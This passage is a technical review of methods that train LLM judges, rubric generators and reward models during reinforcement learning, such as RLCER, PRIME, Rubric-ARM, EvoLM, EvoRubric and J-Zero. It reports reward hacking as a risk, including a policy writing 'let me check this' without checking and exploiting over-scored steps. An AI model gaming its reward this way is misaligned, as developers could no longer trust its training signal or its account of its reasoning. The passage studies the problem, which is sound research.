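An ablation on the larger model suggests that the validity reward works as intended. When the rubric writer earned a reward only for correct formatting, the average correlation between its criteria and correct answers stayed flat, and the criteria became steadily easier for the policy to meet. With the validity reward, the correlation rose and the policy's rubric score fell because the criteria became harder. The full method gradually overtook the ablated version on the mathematics benchmarks. The ablated version still beat outcome-only training, so part of the gain came from scoring the reasoning at all, and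 the rest from training the rubric writer.

Sheng and colleagues also ran a version in which the rubric score was the solver's only reward. The policy's accuracy still improved, whereas with random rewards it did not improve and at one point dropped suddenly. They conclude that the model's own rubrics can guide training "even without outcome rewards". This run still appears to have depended on known answers, because they define the rubric score as counting only valid criteria, and finding the valid ones requires the known answers. They mention no exception for this run in the appendix.

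The filter can pass on much information about the answers. In the example above, three of the four correct solutions meet criterion A, but only one of the four wrong ones does. Rewarding solutions that meet A therefore favours correct answers, and would do so just as much if A were about punctuation. A better control would be to put meaningless criteria through the same filter and see whether the policy still improved.

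### Updating a process reward model during the run

The PRIME method also learns a standard for reasoning from correct answers, but it stores that standard in a network's weights instead of in sentences. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used it to train a *process reward model*, which scores the parts of a solution as well as the whole. PRIME needs only a verdict on the final answer, whereas having people label every step as good or bad is too expensive to repeat as the policy changes.

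Its reward model is itself a language model, and it scores a solution y by comparing two probabilities:

r(y) = β · log(π_φ(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π_φ(y) is the probability of the solution's text under the reward model, and π_ref(y) is its probability under a frozen reference model. Training adjusts the reward model so that 1 / (1 + e^(−r)) predicts whether the answer is correct. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term for each token, which is that token's reward. Cui and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a token that is twice as probable under the reward model as under the reference model gets a reward of about 0.035.

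At each step, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems, and a program checks them. These results update the reward model, and the policy then learns from both the token rewards and whether the final answer was correct.

Cui and colleagues compared three versions of the reward model. They trained the first in advance on 500,000 additional examples and then froze it. The second had the same advance training but kept learning from the policy's latest answers. The third started as a copy of the initial policy and learned only during the run. To measure accuracy, they paired correct answers with wrong ones and checked which the reward model scored higher. The frozen model's accuracy started high but declined steadily, while the accuracy of the two learning models rose. The policy did better on test problems with either learning model than with the frozen one, and best with the model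 that had no advance training.

Unlike the results of Singh and colleagues, these show a frozen judge becoming less accurate within a single run. However, the judge was trained beforehand on other models' answers, and one trained on the policy's own early answers might have stayed accurate for longer.

After 240 steps, the policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained only on final answers. Both started from 28.8%. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds instead of 531 because the reward model was also being trained. But PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it got there in about half the time.

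Token rewards also carry risks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that errors in step rewards accumulate when the rewards are added up, and that a policy can learn to exploit steps that score too highly. PRIME's final-answer check limits this, but it requires an outcome that a program can score. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as suitable only for tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome, which is slightly too strict, since Cui and colleagues scored code by the share of tests it passed.

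### Learning criteria from preference pairs

Where no program can score the outcome, preference pairs can replace known answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a rubric generator and a judge, each with 8 billion parameters, in a method called Rubric-ARM. The generator writes a rubric from the question alone, so it cannot tailor the rubric to the preferred answer. The judge then reads the question, the rubric and two answers, and predicts which answer is labelled as preferred. Both models are trained with a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

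One test question describes the suffering that wars cause and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. Of two other judges, one wrongly chose an answer about armed conflict, and the other gave confused reasoning and no decision. Rubric-ARM's generator wrote a hard rule that the answer must directly address whether a thumb war is violent, and its judge then chose correctly.

After a warm-up on examples, the two models train in turns. The judge trains first, using one stored rubric per question, while the generator is frozen. Then the generator trains while the judge is frozen. Xu and colleagues repeated this for three rounds, with new data in each.

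They justify this order by comparing how noisy the updates are. Let p be the probability that the judge picks the right answer when it uses a particular rubric, and let u_j and u_r be the gradients for the judge and the rubric generator. With a stored rubric, the variance of the judge's update is

p(1 − p) · ‖u_j‖²

which comes entirely from chance in the judge's verdict. The variance of the generator's update is

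E[p(1 − p) · ‖u_r‖²] + Var(p · u_r)

The first term again comes from chance in the verdict. The second comes from the generator sampling different rubrics, which lead to different success rates and push the weights in different directions. This term can be large early in training, when the rubrics vary a lot.

The generator's updates are provably noisier only if its gradient is not too small compared with the judge's. Specifically, the ratio of the two has to exceed

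√((1 − p) / (1 − p + Cp))

where C, between 0 and 1, measures how much the updates differ from one rubric to another. If p is 0.7 and C is 0.5, the generator's gradient has to be at least 68% as large as the judge's. Xu and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because both models write texts of similar length, but they offer no measurements to support it. Their calculation also uses the raw reward of 0 or 1, whereas they train with GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. So the theorem gives a plausible reason to start with the judge, but it does not prove that doing so produces a better one.

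In the experiment, training the judge first gave an average accuracy of 74.8% over ten benchmarks, compared with 72.4% for the reverse order. Most of the difference came from one benchmark on following precise instructions, where accuracy was 41.9% with the judge trained first and 24.4% with the reverse order. The reverse order did better on four of the other nine. The evidence for training the judge first is therefore fairly weak.

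There is better evidence that training on preferences helps at all. An untrained model of the same size, with prompts for writing and applying rubrics, averaged 58.9%. Rubric-RM, an earlier system in which the generator and judge learned separately by imitating examples, reached 70.1%. Rubric-ARM's 74.8% is a clear improvement, but it both replaced imitation with reinforcement learning and trained the two models against each other. The ablations cover the order of training and a reward for judging in the correct format, but no run trained only the judge, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better rubrics.

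After training the generator and judge, Xu and colleagues froze both and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, so Rubric-ARM served as a fixed external judge. The policy's average score on tests of instruction following and human preference rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when the rewards came from RM-R1, a judge that reasons without rubrics trained in this way. In a separate experiment, the policy improved in each of three rounds of preference training, with no visible sign that the judge had stopped being useful by then.

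Preference labels are also less reliable than known answers. A generator is rewarded for any criterion that helps predict them, so if the people who compared the answers tended to choose longer ones, it could learn to write criteria that favor length. Some preferences in such datasets also come from AI models rather than people. Xu and colleagues' warm-up data, for example, came partly from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI feedback.

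### Kimi K2's critic

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to use tasks with known answers to improve a model's judgement on tasks without them. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that acts as both policy and judge, which it calls the actor and the critic. The actor writes several answers to an open-ended request, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs against written rubrics.

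Training does not change these rubrics. Three core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone. Two others, meant to prevent reward hacking, prohibit an answer from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why it is a good answer. Moonshot's data team wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic can weigh the rest against its own judgment of what makes a good answer.

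Moonshot's critic first learned from preference data during supervised training. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating it with the policy's latest answers to tasks that have verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and coding. The idea is that a critic that gets better at recognising correct solutions will also get better at judging essays and advice, and that constant updates will keep its judgments suited to the policy as it changes.

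The report presents the benefits as a consequence of the design and does not test them separately. It does not report how well the critic agreed with people before and after these updates, or compare it with a critic that stopped learning. The finished model did well on open-ended tasks. It won 65.4% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o on an internal Chinese benchmark, and in July 2025 it ranked fifth on a public leaderboard based on users' blind votes. But as with *DeepSeek-V4*, these results do not measure how much the critic contributed.

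In the appendix, Moonshot warns that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous. The rubrics penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation, so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. Training the critic on mathematics is unlikely to correct this, because a mathematical answer is right or wrong however confidently the model states it. If weaker solutions contain more hedging, the critic could learn to penalise hedging even more heavily.

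### Where the tests go wrong

Eight solutions are too few to measure a correlation well. Suppose a criterion is unrelated to correctness, four of the eight solutions meet it, and four are correct. Of the 70 ways to choose which four solutions meet the criterion, 17 include at least three correct solutions, which gives a correlation of 0.5 or more. The criterion therefore passes RLCER's test 24% of the time. If three or five solutions meet the criterion instead, it passes half the time. With 64 solutions, the number sampled in *DeepSeekMath*, an unrelated criterion would pass only about 4% of the time if half the solutions met it and half were correct.

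For the rubric writer, much of this noise should average out over thousands of problems, because useful criteria pass more often than useless ones. The solver is also partly protected, because a criterion that passes by luck still gives most of its points to correct solutions. But the solver learns nothing about reasoning from those points that it could not have learned from the answers alone. A developer could reduce the noise by raising the threshold or, with more compute, by sampling more solutions or keeping only criteria that also pass on a second group of solutions.

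More samples cannot show that a criterion describes the cause of a correct answer, as one of Sheng and colleagues' examples illustrates. A model had to count the years after 2013 and before 10000 that consist of four consecutive digits in any order. There are 149, but it answered 131. The rubric writer attributed the error to listing cases by hand instead of using a formula, and Sheng and colleagues present this as the key mistake.

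The solution suggests a different cause. For the digits 0 to 3 and for the digits 1 to 4, the model correctly listed the years that begin with 2 but omitted those that begin with 3 or 4. It missed 6 years in the first set and 12 in the second, which accounts for the error of 18. A complete list would have given the right answer, and a formula would have produced the same error if applied only to years beginning with 2. Listing by hand may well be more common in wrong solutions, but training the model to avoid it would not necessarily fix the omission.

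The policy can also learn to meet a criterion without doing what made it useful. If checking a result correlates with correct answers, the model may start to write "let me check this" without checking anything. RLCER offers some protection that a rubric frozen before training lacks, because it retests the criteria on every group of solutions. Once empty checks become common, meeting the criterion should correlate less with correct answers, and the criterion should stop counting.

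Sheng and colleagues came closer to a causal test by putting the generated rubrics into the prompt as hints, which improved the model's accuracy. This suggests that at least some of the criteria describe things worth doing. But the rubric writer reads a solution before writing the criteria, so the hints may also have contained useful details about the particular problem.

RLCER's formulas also seem to handle penalties backwards. When the verifier marks a penalty criterion as true, the solution contains the flaw, so a useful penalty should correlate *negatively* with correctness. But the rule keeps only criteria with a correlation above +0.2. Taken literally, it discards the useful penalties and keeps any that penalize traits more common in correct solutions. The code may reverse the sign for penalties, but Sheng and colleagues do not mention it.

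Finally, testing the proposed criteria cannot reveal a fault that none of them mentions. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) addresses this problem for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. Its rubric writer receives reports on successful and failed runs and a list of failures that no existing criterion caught, and is prompted to prioritize those failures. It is also prompted to write sharper replacements for criteria that flagged nearly every run. As in RLCER, new criteria must separate success from failure. Under the prompt's instructions, a criterion carries no information if a judge would find that successful runs violate it too.

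### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

All these methods work best on tasks that already have known answers or plenty of labels, which is where developers need them least. Their value for essays, advice or research plans depends on whether criteria learned on one kind of task also work on another.

RLCER provides little evidence on this. It trained its policy only on mathematics. The policy usually improved on science questions too, but those also have known answers, and the test measured the policy's reasoning rather than its criteria. Sheng and colleagues say they do not know whether the method works on tasks without verifiable answers.

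Criteria learned from correct answers probably transfer only partly to open-ended tasks. Correct answers can train a judge to value whatever helps to produce them, such as checking a calculation or considering every case, and these habits are also useful in a legal analysis or a research plan. But much of what makes an essay good has no effect on whether a mathematical answer is correct. A proof can be tedious, badly organised and hard to read and still be right. RLCER's test would therefore tend to reject criteria about these faults, and training a critic on mathematical verdicts would not reward it for learning them.

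Moonshot at least trains the critic itself, so it avoids the problem that Sun and colleagues found when they rewarded only solving. But its method relies on the critic's skill at judging correctness carrying over to the quite different task of judging taste.

Training on preference labels seems to transfer somewhat better, though still imperfectly. Xu and colleagues tested Rubric-ARM on preferences between pieces of creative and functional writing, a domain none of the compared judges had trained on. It agreed with the labels 63.2% of the time, compared with 60.3% for Rubric-RM and 50% for guessing. Its lead over Rubric-RM was 2.9 points, down from 4.7 on the main benchmarks. A policy trained with Rubric-ARM's rewards improved on a creative writing benchmark, but it beat the best competing method by only half a point, 39.3 to 38.8.

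For now, it is safer to collect some labels from the kind of task the judge will evaluate. Yang and colleagues describe Baichuan-M2, a medical model trained with a simulated patient and a rubric generator. They attribute the benefit to evidence and criteria from medicine, and point out that medical records, real conversations and human standards still determined what the evaluator learned to reward. Mixing a few known answers into a run that otherwise judges itself takes less effort, but those answers can only correct the kinds of error they cover.

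Moonshot's idea would not be difficult to test directly. A developer could train two copies of a critic from the same starting point, one with updates from mathematics and coding tasks and one without, then compare how often each agrees with people about essays and advice. Repeating the comparison at several points in the run would also show whether the updates keep the critic up to date as the policy changes.

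## Training the criteria from the model's own outputs

A model can generate data for training a judge without known answers or human preferences, but its answers still have to be ranked. The earliest of these methods used the model's own scores. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new question and scored them out of 5 under a fixed prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.9% after the initial training, 15.4% after one round of training on its own pairs and 20.4% after two. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning,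 and Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement in its judging to level off.

After the initial examples, that model got no training data for grading, so its grading could improve only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains the grading too, by having the model compare its own judgments of an answer and learn to prefer the better one. Over four iterations, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. A self-rewarding run with the same control on answer length reached 34.9% in the third iteration and only 35.5% in the fourth. Meta-Rewarding trained the judge only in the first two iterations. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), the judge's agreement with people and with GPT-4 improved more slowly in later iterations, probably because model-written answers differ from human-written ones.

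Both methods kept the same five-point rubric throughout, so the model could get better at applying it but could not add or drop criteria.

### How EvoLM trains a rubric generator

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to write the criteria. Qwen3-8B acts as both policy and rubric generator, with a different prompt for each role. The generator reads only the question and writes a rubric, which a much smaller frozen judge, Qwen3-1.7B, uses to score each answer from 0 to 1. The judge is deliberately small because, if a weak judge can give useful scores, most of the useful information must be in the rubric.

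Li and colleagues treat the rubric as a *latent variable*, meaning something unobserved that explains an observation. The observation is that answer a⁺ is better than answer a⁻, and the explanation is a rubric under which a⁺ deserves the higher score. If J(a) is the judge's score for an answer under rubric r, the probability of the observed preference is

P(a⁺ beats a⁻ | r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(J(a⁺) − J(a⁻))))

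This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with rubric-based scores in place of a reward model's output. Ideally, one would work out which rubrics are most probable given the preference, but that would mean adding up probabilities over every possible text. Variational inference, a standard way around this problem, instead trains the generator to approximate the answer by maximising

average of log P(a⁺ beats a⁻ | r) − KL(generator ‖ original model)

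The first term favours rubrics that lead the judge to reproduce the preference. The second discourages the generator from moving far from the rubrics the original model would write.

In practice, Li and colleagues replace the logarithm with the plain gap between the scores and add a reward for valid formatting:

reward = 0.7 × (J(a⁺) − J(a⁻)) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

Both versions reward a wider gap, so the derivation is a reasonable motivation for this formula, though it does not yield it exactly.

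Suppose a validly formatted rubric leads the judge to score the preferred answer 0.8 and the other 0.5. The rubric's reward is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51. Swapping the labels on the two answers changes the gap to −0.3 and the reward to 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 = 0.09. A second rubric that leads the judge to the opposite scores would get 0.09 under the original labels and 0.51 under the swapped ones. In a GRPO group of these two rubrics, the first would get an advantage of +1 and the second −1, and swapping the labels would reverse the signs. The generator therefore learns whatever ordering the labels give, whether or not the preferred answer is better.

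Training alternates between 50 steps for the policy and 50 for the generator. In a policy step, the model writes eight answers to each of 64 questions, and all eight are scored with the same rubric. If they all get the same score, the software discards the group and samples more until it has 64 groups whose scores vary. This reduces the waste from advantage collapse without changing the rubric, so it would also work with a fixed rubric.

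### Three ways to label a pair

The orderings come from the policy's own answers. In a *temporal contrast* pair, the policy's current answer counts as better than one it wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. In an *inferred question* pair, the policy infers a question from one of its answers, then answers the inferred question. The original answer counts as better than the new one, which teaches the generator to check that an answer addresses the question. In a *rubric-conditioned* pair, the policy answers once with a rubric in its prompt and once without, and the answer written with the rubric counts as better.

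Nobody checks these labels. The rubric-conditioned pairs are the most circular, because the rubric comes from the generator being trained. An answer written to satisfy that rubric will tend to score well under similar rubrics, even if the criteria are wrong.

Temporal contrast depends on the policy improving, and can be very noisy when improvement is slow. Suppose the policy gets a question right 60% of the time at the earlier step and 62% at the later one. If we sample one answer from each step, there is a 24.8% chance that only the later answer is right and a 22.8% chance that only the earlier one is. When exactly one answer is right, the method therefore labels the right one as better just 52% of the time. If accuracy had risen from 40% to 60%, the figure would be 69%. Pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong also get a label, so the generator may learn to treat a drift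 in style as a gain in quality. Li and colleagues do not report how often the later answer was actually better.

The paper's description of the default setting is also inconsistent. According to the method section, all three kinds of pair are active by default and equally likely. According to the ablation table and the appendix, the main run used only temporal contrast, and using all three lowered the policy's average from 69.3 to 67.8. The headline result therefore seems to come from temporal contrast alone.

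### What joint training added

Li and colleagues trained each policy for 500 steps and tested it on twelve benchmarks. In the sequential runs, the generator trained first with the policy frozen, then the policy trained with the generator frozen. The best sequential run used rubric-conditioned pairs. The judging column below gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge can pick the best answer. The last two columns are averages of the published scores.

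| Source of the rewards | Judging accuracy | Policy, all 12 benchmarks | Policy, 2 coding benchmarks | Policy, other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM, joint training | 46.0 | 69.3 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
| EvoLM, best sequential run | 46.0 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 67.2 |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 66.7 | 61.9 | 67.7 |
| Scalar reward model (Skywork) | 86.4 | 59.7 | 57.1 | 60.2 |

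Joint training scored highest, 2.6 points ahead of GPT-4.1's rubrics and 9.6 ahead of the scalar reward model. (The abstract's 3.9% and 16% are relative differences.) But its whole lead over the two sets of untrained rubrics comes from coding, and the three policies did about equally well on the other ten benchmarks.

This is a little awkward for a method meant for tasks without checkable answers, because a program can check code by running it. On AlpacaEval, the benchmark closest to everyday open-ended requests, the jointly trained policy scored 42.2, below policies using untrained rubrics from Qwen3-8B (45.9) and GPT-4.1 (45.5) but above the best sequential run (35.1).

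The one-point lead over sequential training is weak evidence that the generator has to learn alongside the policy, because the two runs used different preference pairs. Temporal contrast requires a policy that changes. When both runs used rubric-conditioned pairs, joint training averaged 68.6 and sequential training 68.3. When both used inferred-question pairs, the averages were 68.6 and 68.0.

Changing other settings moved the average by at least as much as the one-point gain from joint training. Alternating every 2, 10, 20 or 100 steps instead of every 50 gave averages between 67.9 and 68.7. Li and colleagues report the 50-step setting, which scored best of the five, so some of its lead may be luck. Rewording the generator's prompt raised the average from 67.6 to 69.5, nearly twice the gain from joint training.

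The results for different judges look noisy too:

| Frozen judge | Judging accuracy | Policy average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1 | 67.9 |
| 1.7B | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| 4B | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| 8B | 59.5 | 67.1 |
| 14B | 67.6 | 69.0 |
| 32B | 66.5 | 67.7 |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the rubric's content matters more than the judge's ability. They suggest that larger judges tolerate vague criteria, which puts less pressure on the generator to be precise. That could explain why the 4-billion-parameter judge did worse than the smaller one, but not why the 14-billion-parameter judge did nearly as well. Random variation between runs seems at least as likely an explanation. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, a conference version of the work, rewards the generator simply for a correct ranking. In that version, the 0.6-billion-parameter judge gave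 an average of 70.0, compared with 69.5 for the main joint-training result.

Another ablation raises doubts about how much the rubrics mattered. When the generator earned a reward only for a correct ranking, it gradually stopped following the required format, and by the end only 23% of its rubrics were valid. Yet the policy averaged 69.5, slightly above the main run. A language model can often make sense of a malformed rubric, so the other 77% were not necessarily useless. But the result casts doubt on Li and colleagues' claim that the format reward is "essential".

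They also tried separate models for the policy and the generator. The separate generator's rubrics were 2.4 points more accurate on RewardBench 2, but the policy's average was 69.3 either way. Sharing weights halved the memory needed.

### What the trained rubrics contain

Training made the criteria longer and more specific. Their average length rose from 59 to 112 characters, and the share that were mere labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 23.5% to 0.3%. The share containing a specific value, such as a number or formula, rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

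One question asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The answer is 144, the area of a square with sides of 12. The untrained model wrote five criteria of equal weight, such as using a correct method to find the maximum. The trained generator put 80% of the weight on whether the answer is 144, which a small judge can check far more easily than a proof.

In their prompt, Li and colleagues tell the generator to state the expected answer in a criterion with a very high weight, such as 0.8, when a question has a short, verifiable answer. They nonetheless describe this as a strategy that the generator discovers. The number 144 was already in the rubric at step 100. Training made such criteria more detailed and perhaps more common.

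The strategy also requires the generator to solve the problem first. If it gets the wrong answer, it writes the wrong number into the rubric, and the judge then marks correct answers down. The policy shares the generator's weights, so it is likely to make the same mistake.

On open-ended questions, the reward favours qualities the small judge can recognise. For a question about a constant sense of dread, the rubric at step 100 gave clear, empathetic language a weight of 0.30. By step 1,000, tone had a weight of 0.10, and 0.60 went to addressing the feeling and offering coping strategies such as grounding techniques. This is only one case, and the later rubric is arguably more useful. But rewarding the generator for score gaps gives it an incentive to move weight away from qualities that are hard for a small judge to assess.

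The best evidence that the rubrics improved comes from comparing the small judge's choices with rankings based on expert-written rubrics. Experts had written a rubric for each question in HealthBench and ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, and GPT-4.1 used these to rank pairs of answers. On HealthBench, the small judge agreed with the rankings 58.4% of the time when it used EvoLM's rubrics, 53.0% with untrained Qwen3-8B's and 52.5% with GPT-4.1's. On ResearchQA, the figures were 59.3%, 57.2% and 51.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so agreement was still low, but the generator had seen no expert rubrics in training.

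### Using a trained generator after freezing it

Li and colleagues also froze the trained generator and used it to train other policies from scratch. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2 with the generator's rubrics and 64.4 with GPT-4.1's, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.9 and 45.7 respectively. The generator had never trained on either model's answers, so its criteria must describe something more general than the weaknesses of one policy.

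Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.8 when trained jointly with its own rubrics, and 3.1 points higher with frozen rubrics from Qwen3-8B. This supports reusing a rubric generator across models, but it weakens the case for constant adaptation. It doesn't show that freezing is better in itself, because Qwen3-8B is a stronger model and probably writes better rubrics. It does suggest that the quality of the rubric generator can matter more than whether it is updated along with the policy. For OLMo-3-7B, joint training made almost no difference, averaging 64.0 compared with 63.9 for a frozen, untrained generator.

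The rubrics carried over less reliably to other judges. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the trained rubrics raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 39.7% to 62.4%. They raised it by only 3.4 points with OLMo-3-7B and lowered it by 1.4 points with Mistral-7B. The generator seems to have learned partly what makes a good criterion and partly what a Qwen judge can use.

### EvoRubric and agreement between rubrics

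*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a different method from EvoRubrics, also uses one policy in both roles, but it does not assume that one answer is better than another. It rewards a rubric largely for agreeing with other rubrics.

For each question, the policy writes eight answers. It then reads them and the existing criteria, and writes four sets of new criteria meant to capture differences the existing ones miss. A *meta-verifier*, a frozen copy of the initial policy, rejects criteria that are false, redundant, trivial or impossible to check. GPT-OSS-120B, also frozen, grades the answers against the remaining criteria. Each set therefore produces eight scores, one for each answer, and the method measures how well these correlate with the average scores from the other sets.

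Let v be the share of proposed criteria that pass the meta-verifier, ρ the correlation with the other sets (counted as 0 if negative), and d the share of valid criteria that separate the answers. Leaving aside penalties for length and similar faults, the reward for a set works out as

v × (1 + ρ + d)

If the frozen verifier accepts four of five criteria (v = 0.8), the correlation is 0.9, and three of the four valid criteria separate the answers, the set's score is 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.75) = 2.12. Because v multiplies the whole sum, agreement adds little to the score when the verifier rejects most of the criteria.

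Agreement between the sets of criteria is weak evidence that they are right, because the same model writes all four after reading the same answers. If the model wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, all four sets may reward answers that call it safe. If only one set penalizes the error, its scores will differ from the others and it will receive a lower reward. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that consensus does not establish correctness.

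The policy earns part of its reward from criteria that never change. The frozen initial model writes these base rubrics before training, with two to eight criteria per question. Together, the base criteria have the same weight as all the evolving criteria combined. A memory stores up to ten evolved criteria per question to reuse when that question comes up again, and drops any that all the answers now satisfy.

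Guan and colleagues trained separate policies for medicine, writing and science, repeated every run with three random seeds, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the final evaluator. These are the averages over five benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Fixed rubrics | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Rubrics updated by a frozen model of the same size | 53.19 | 59.07 |
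| EvoRubric | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Rubrics updated by an untrained model worked almost no better than fixed ones, so new criteria do not help much just because they are new. An ablation of EvoRubric in medicine tests more directly whether training the rubric writer helps. When the 8-billion-parameter model got no reward for its rubrics but the rest of the method stayed the same, its score fell from 45.13 to 41.58 on HealthBench and from 53.75 to 49.93 on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark. Both differences are much larger than EvoLM's one point. However, Guan and colleagues did not compare EvoRubric with a generator trained in advance and then frozen, so the results support training the generator but don't show that it has to be trained during the run.

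The meta-verifier turned out to be important. Three annotators checked the stored criteria for 20 medical questions after each pass through the training data:

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid criteria, with verifier | 1.08% | 2.01% | 4.52% | 5.10% |
| Invalid criteria, without verifier | 12.08% | 24.24% | 33.12% | 39.06% |

Peer agreement alone could not keep the criteria sound. Without the verifier, the final LLMEval-Med score was 47.81, below the untrained model's 49.25. Even with the verifier, the share of invalid criteria rose after every pass. This rise is a small problem after four passes, but a longer run might do worse because the verifier agreed with the annotators only 78.5% of the time and cannot improve.

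The human evaluation favors EvoRubric less clearly than the benchmarks do. In a blind comparison on 50 medical questions, annotators preferred EvoRubric's answer on 21, preferred the answer from the policy with rubrics from the frozen model on 14, and called the other 15 ties. That difference could easily be chance. EvoRubric's answers were clearly more concise and relevant, but the annotators found almost no difference in factual accuracy.

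### J-Zero and labels from how an answer was produced

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains three models together: a challenger that writes tasks, a solver that answers them, and a judge (a scalar reward model). In each iteration, the challenger trains for 5 steps to write tasks on which the solver scores badly. The solver then trains for 15 steps on the tasks where its scores vary most across answers. Finally, the judge trains for 8 steps on preference pairs built from the other two models' outputs.

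The labels depend on how each answer was produced, not on the judge's own scores, which avoids the most obvious circularity in self-rewarding models. In half the pairs, the solver and the challenger answer the same task, and the solver's answer is labeled better because only the solver is trained to answer well. In the other half, the challenger splits the task into three to five smaller ones, the solver answers these separately, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer is labeled better than the solver's ordinary attempt.

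Unlike Li and colleagues, Chu and colleagues checked their labels. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to choose the better answer in each pair. The solver beat the challenger in 87.9% of pairs in the first iteration, but this later fell to about 66%. The combined answer beat the ordinary one in only 21.1% of pairs in the first iteration and in less than half in the second and third, but in roughly 70–80% in later iterations. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair and ties left out, only about 55% of the judge's labels were right in the first iteration. Breaking up a hard task did not usually give a better answer until the solver became good enough at the parts.

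The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, nevertheless rose from 92.61% to 93.95% over ten iterations. The gain came mainly from hard pairs, in which the better answer has the plainer style, so the judge became less biased toward elaborate answers, at least on this test. Accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85% on hard pairs and fell slightly, from 97.40% to 96.66%, on easy pairs, in which the better answer is also the more elaborate one.

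Chu and colleagues also ran the method with a frozen judge. For a policy that started as Qwen3-4B-Base, the average scores were:

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge, 8B | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Learning judge, 8B | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| Frozen judge, 3B | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| Learning judge, 3B | 52.62 | 22.33 |

The learning judge did better in all four comparisons, with a larger advantage on open-ended tasks. The policy trained with the frozen 8-billion-parameter (8B) judge kept pace with the one trained with the learning judge for about three iterations, then levelled off. These comparisons are some of the most direct evidence that a judge can usefully learn without outside labels. But training with a frozen judge still produced about four-fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths of the gain on open-ended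 ones. Replacing the frozen 8B judge with a frozen 3B one raised the open-ended score by 3.2 points, not far short of the 4.4 points gained by letting the 8B judge learn.

These results also complicate EvoLM's comparison with a scalar reward model. J-Zero's judge starts as a Skywork reward model from the same V2 series as the one that produced the worst policy in Li and colleagues' experiments. Yet J-Zero's solver improved a great deal when trained against this judge, even when the judge was frozen. Li and colleagues blame over-optimisation, which is plausible, since their policies trained for 500 steps with a KL penalty of 0.001, while J-Zero's solver trained for 150 steps with a penalty ten times as large. If so, the poor result may be due as much to how long and how hard they optimised against the reward model as to its lack of a rubric.

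### What stays fixed

The EvoLM and J-Zero methods each depend on parts that training cannot change, on help from before the run, or on both. *EvoLM* says in its abstract that its method needs "no human annotation or external supervision", and J-Zero's name refers to training from "zero data". Both descriptions are fair if they mean that nobody adds labels during the run.

| Method | What decides which answers or criteria are better | Fixed during the run | Outside help before the run |
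|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | The model's own scores | Five-point rubric; model that writes the questions | Human-written answers; grading examples filtered by human rankings |
| Meta-Rewarding | The model's scores, and its comparisons of its own judgments | Five-point rubric; set of questions | The same kind of grading examples |
| EvoLM | The order in which the policy wrote the answers | 1.7B judge; generator's prompt | A model that already follows instructions; about 271,000 collected questions |
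| EvoRubric | Agreement between rubrics, and the meta-verifier | Base rubrics; meta-verifier; 120B grader | A model that already follows instructions; 3,000 questions per domain |
| J-Zero | Which model or procedure produced the answer | Rules for labelling pairs; prompts | A judge already trained on preference data |

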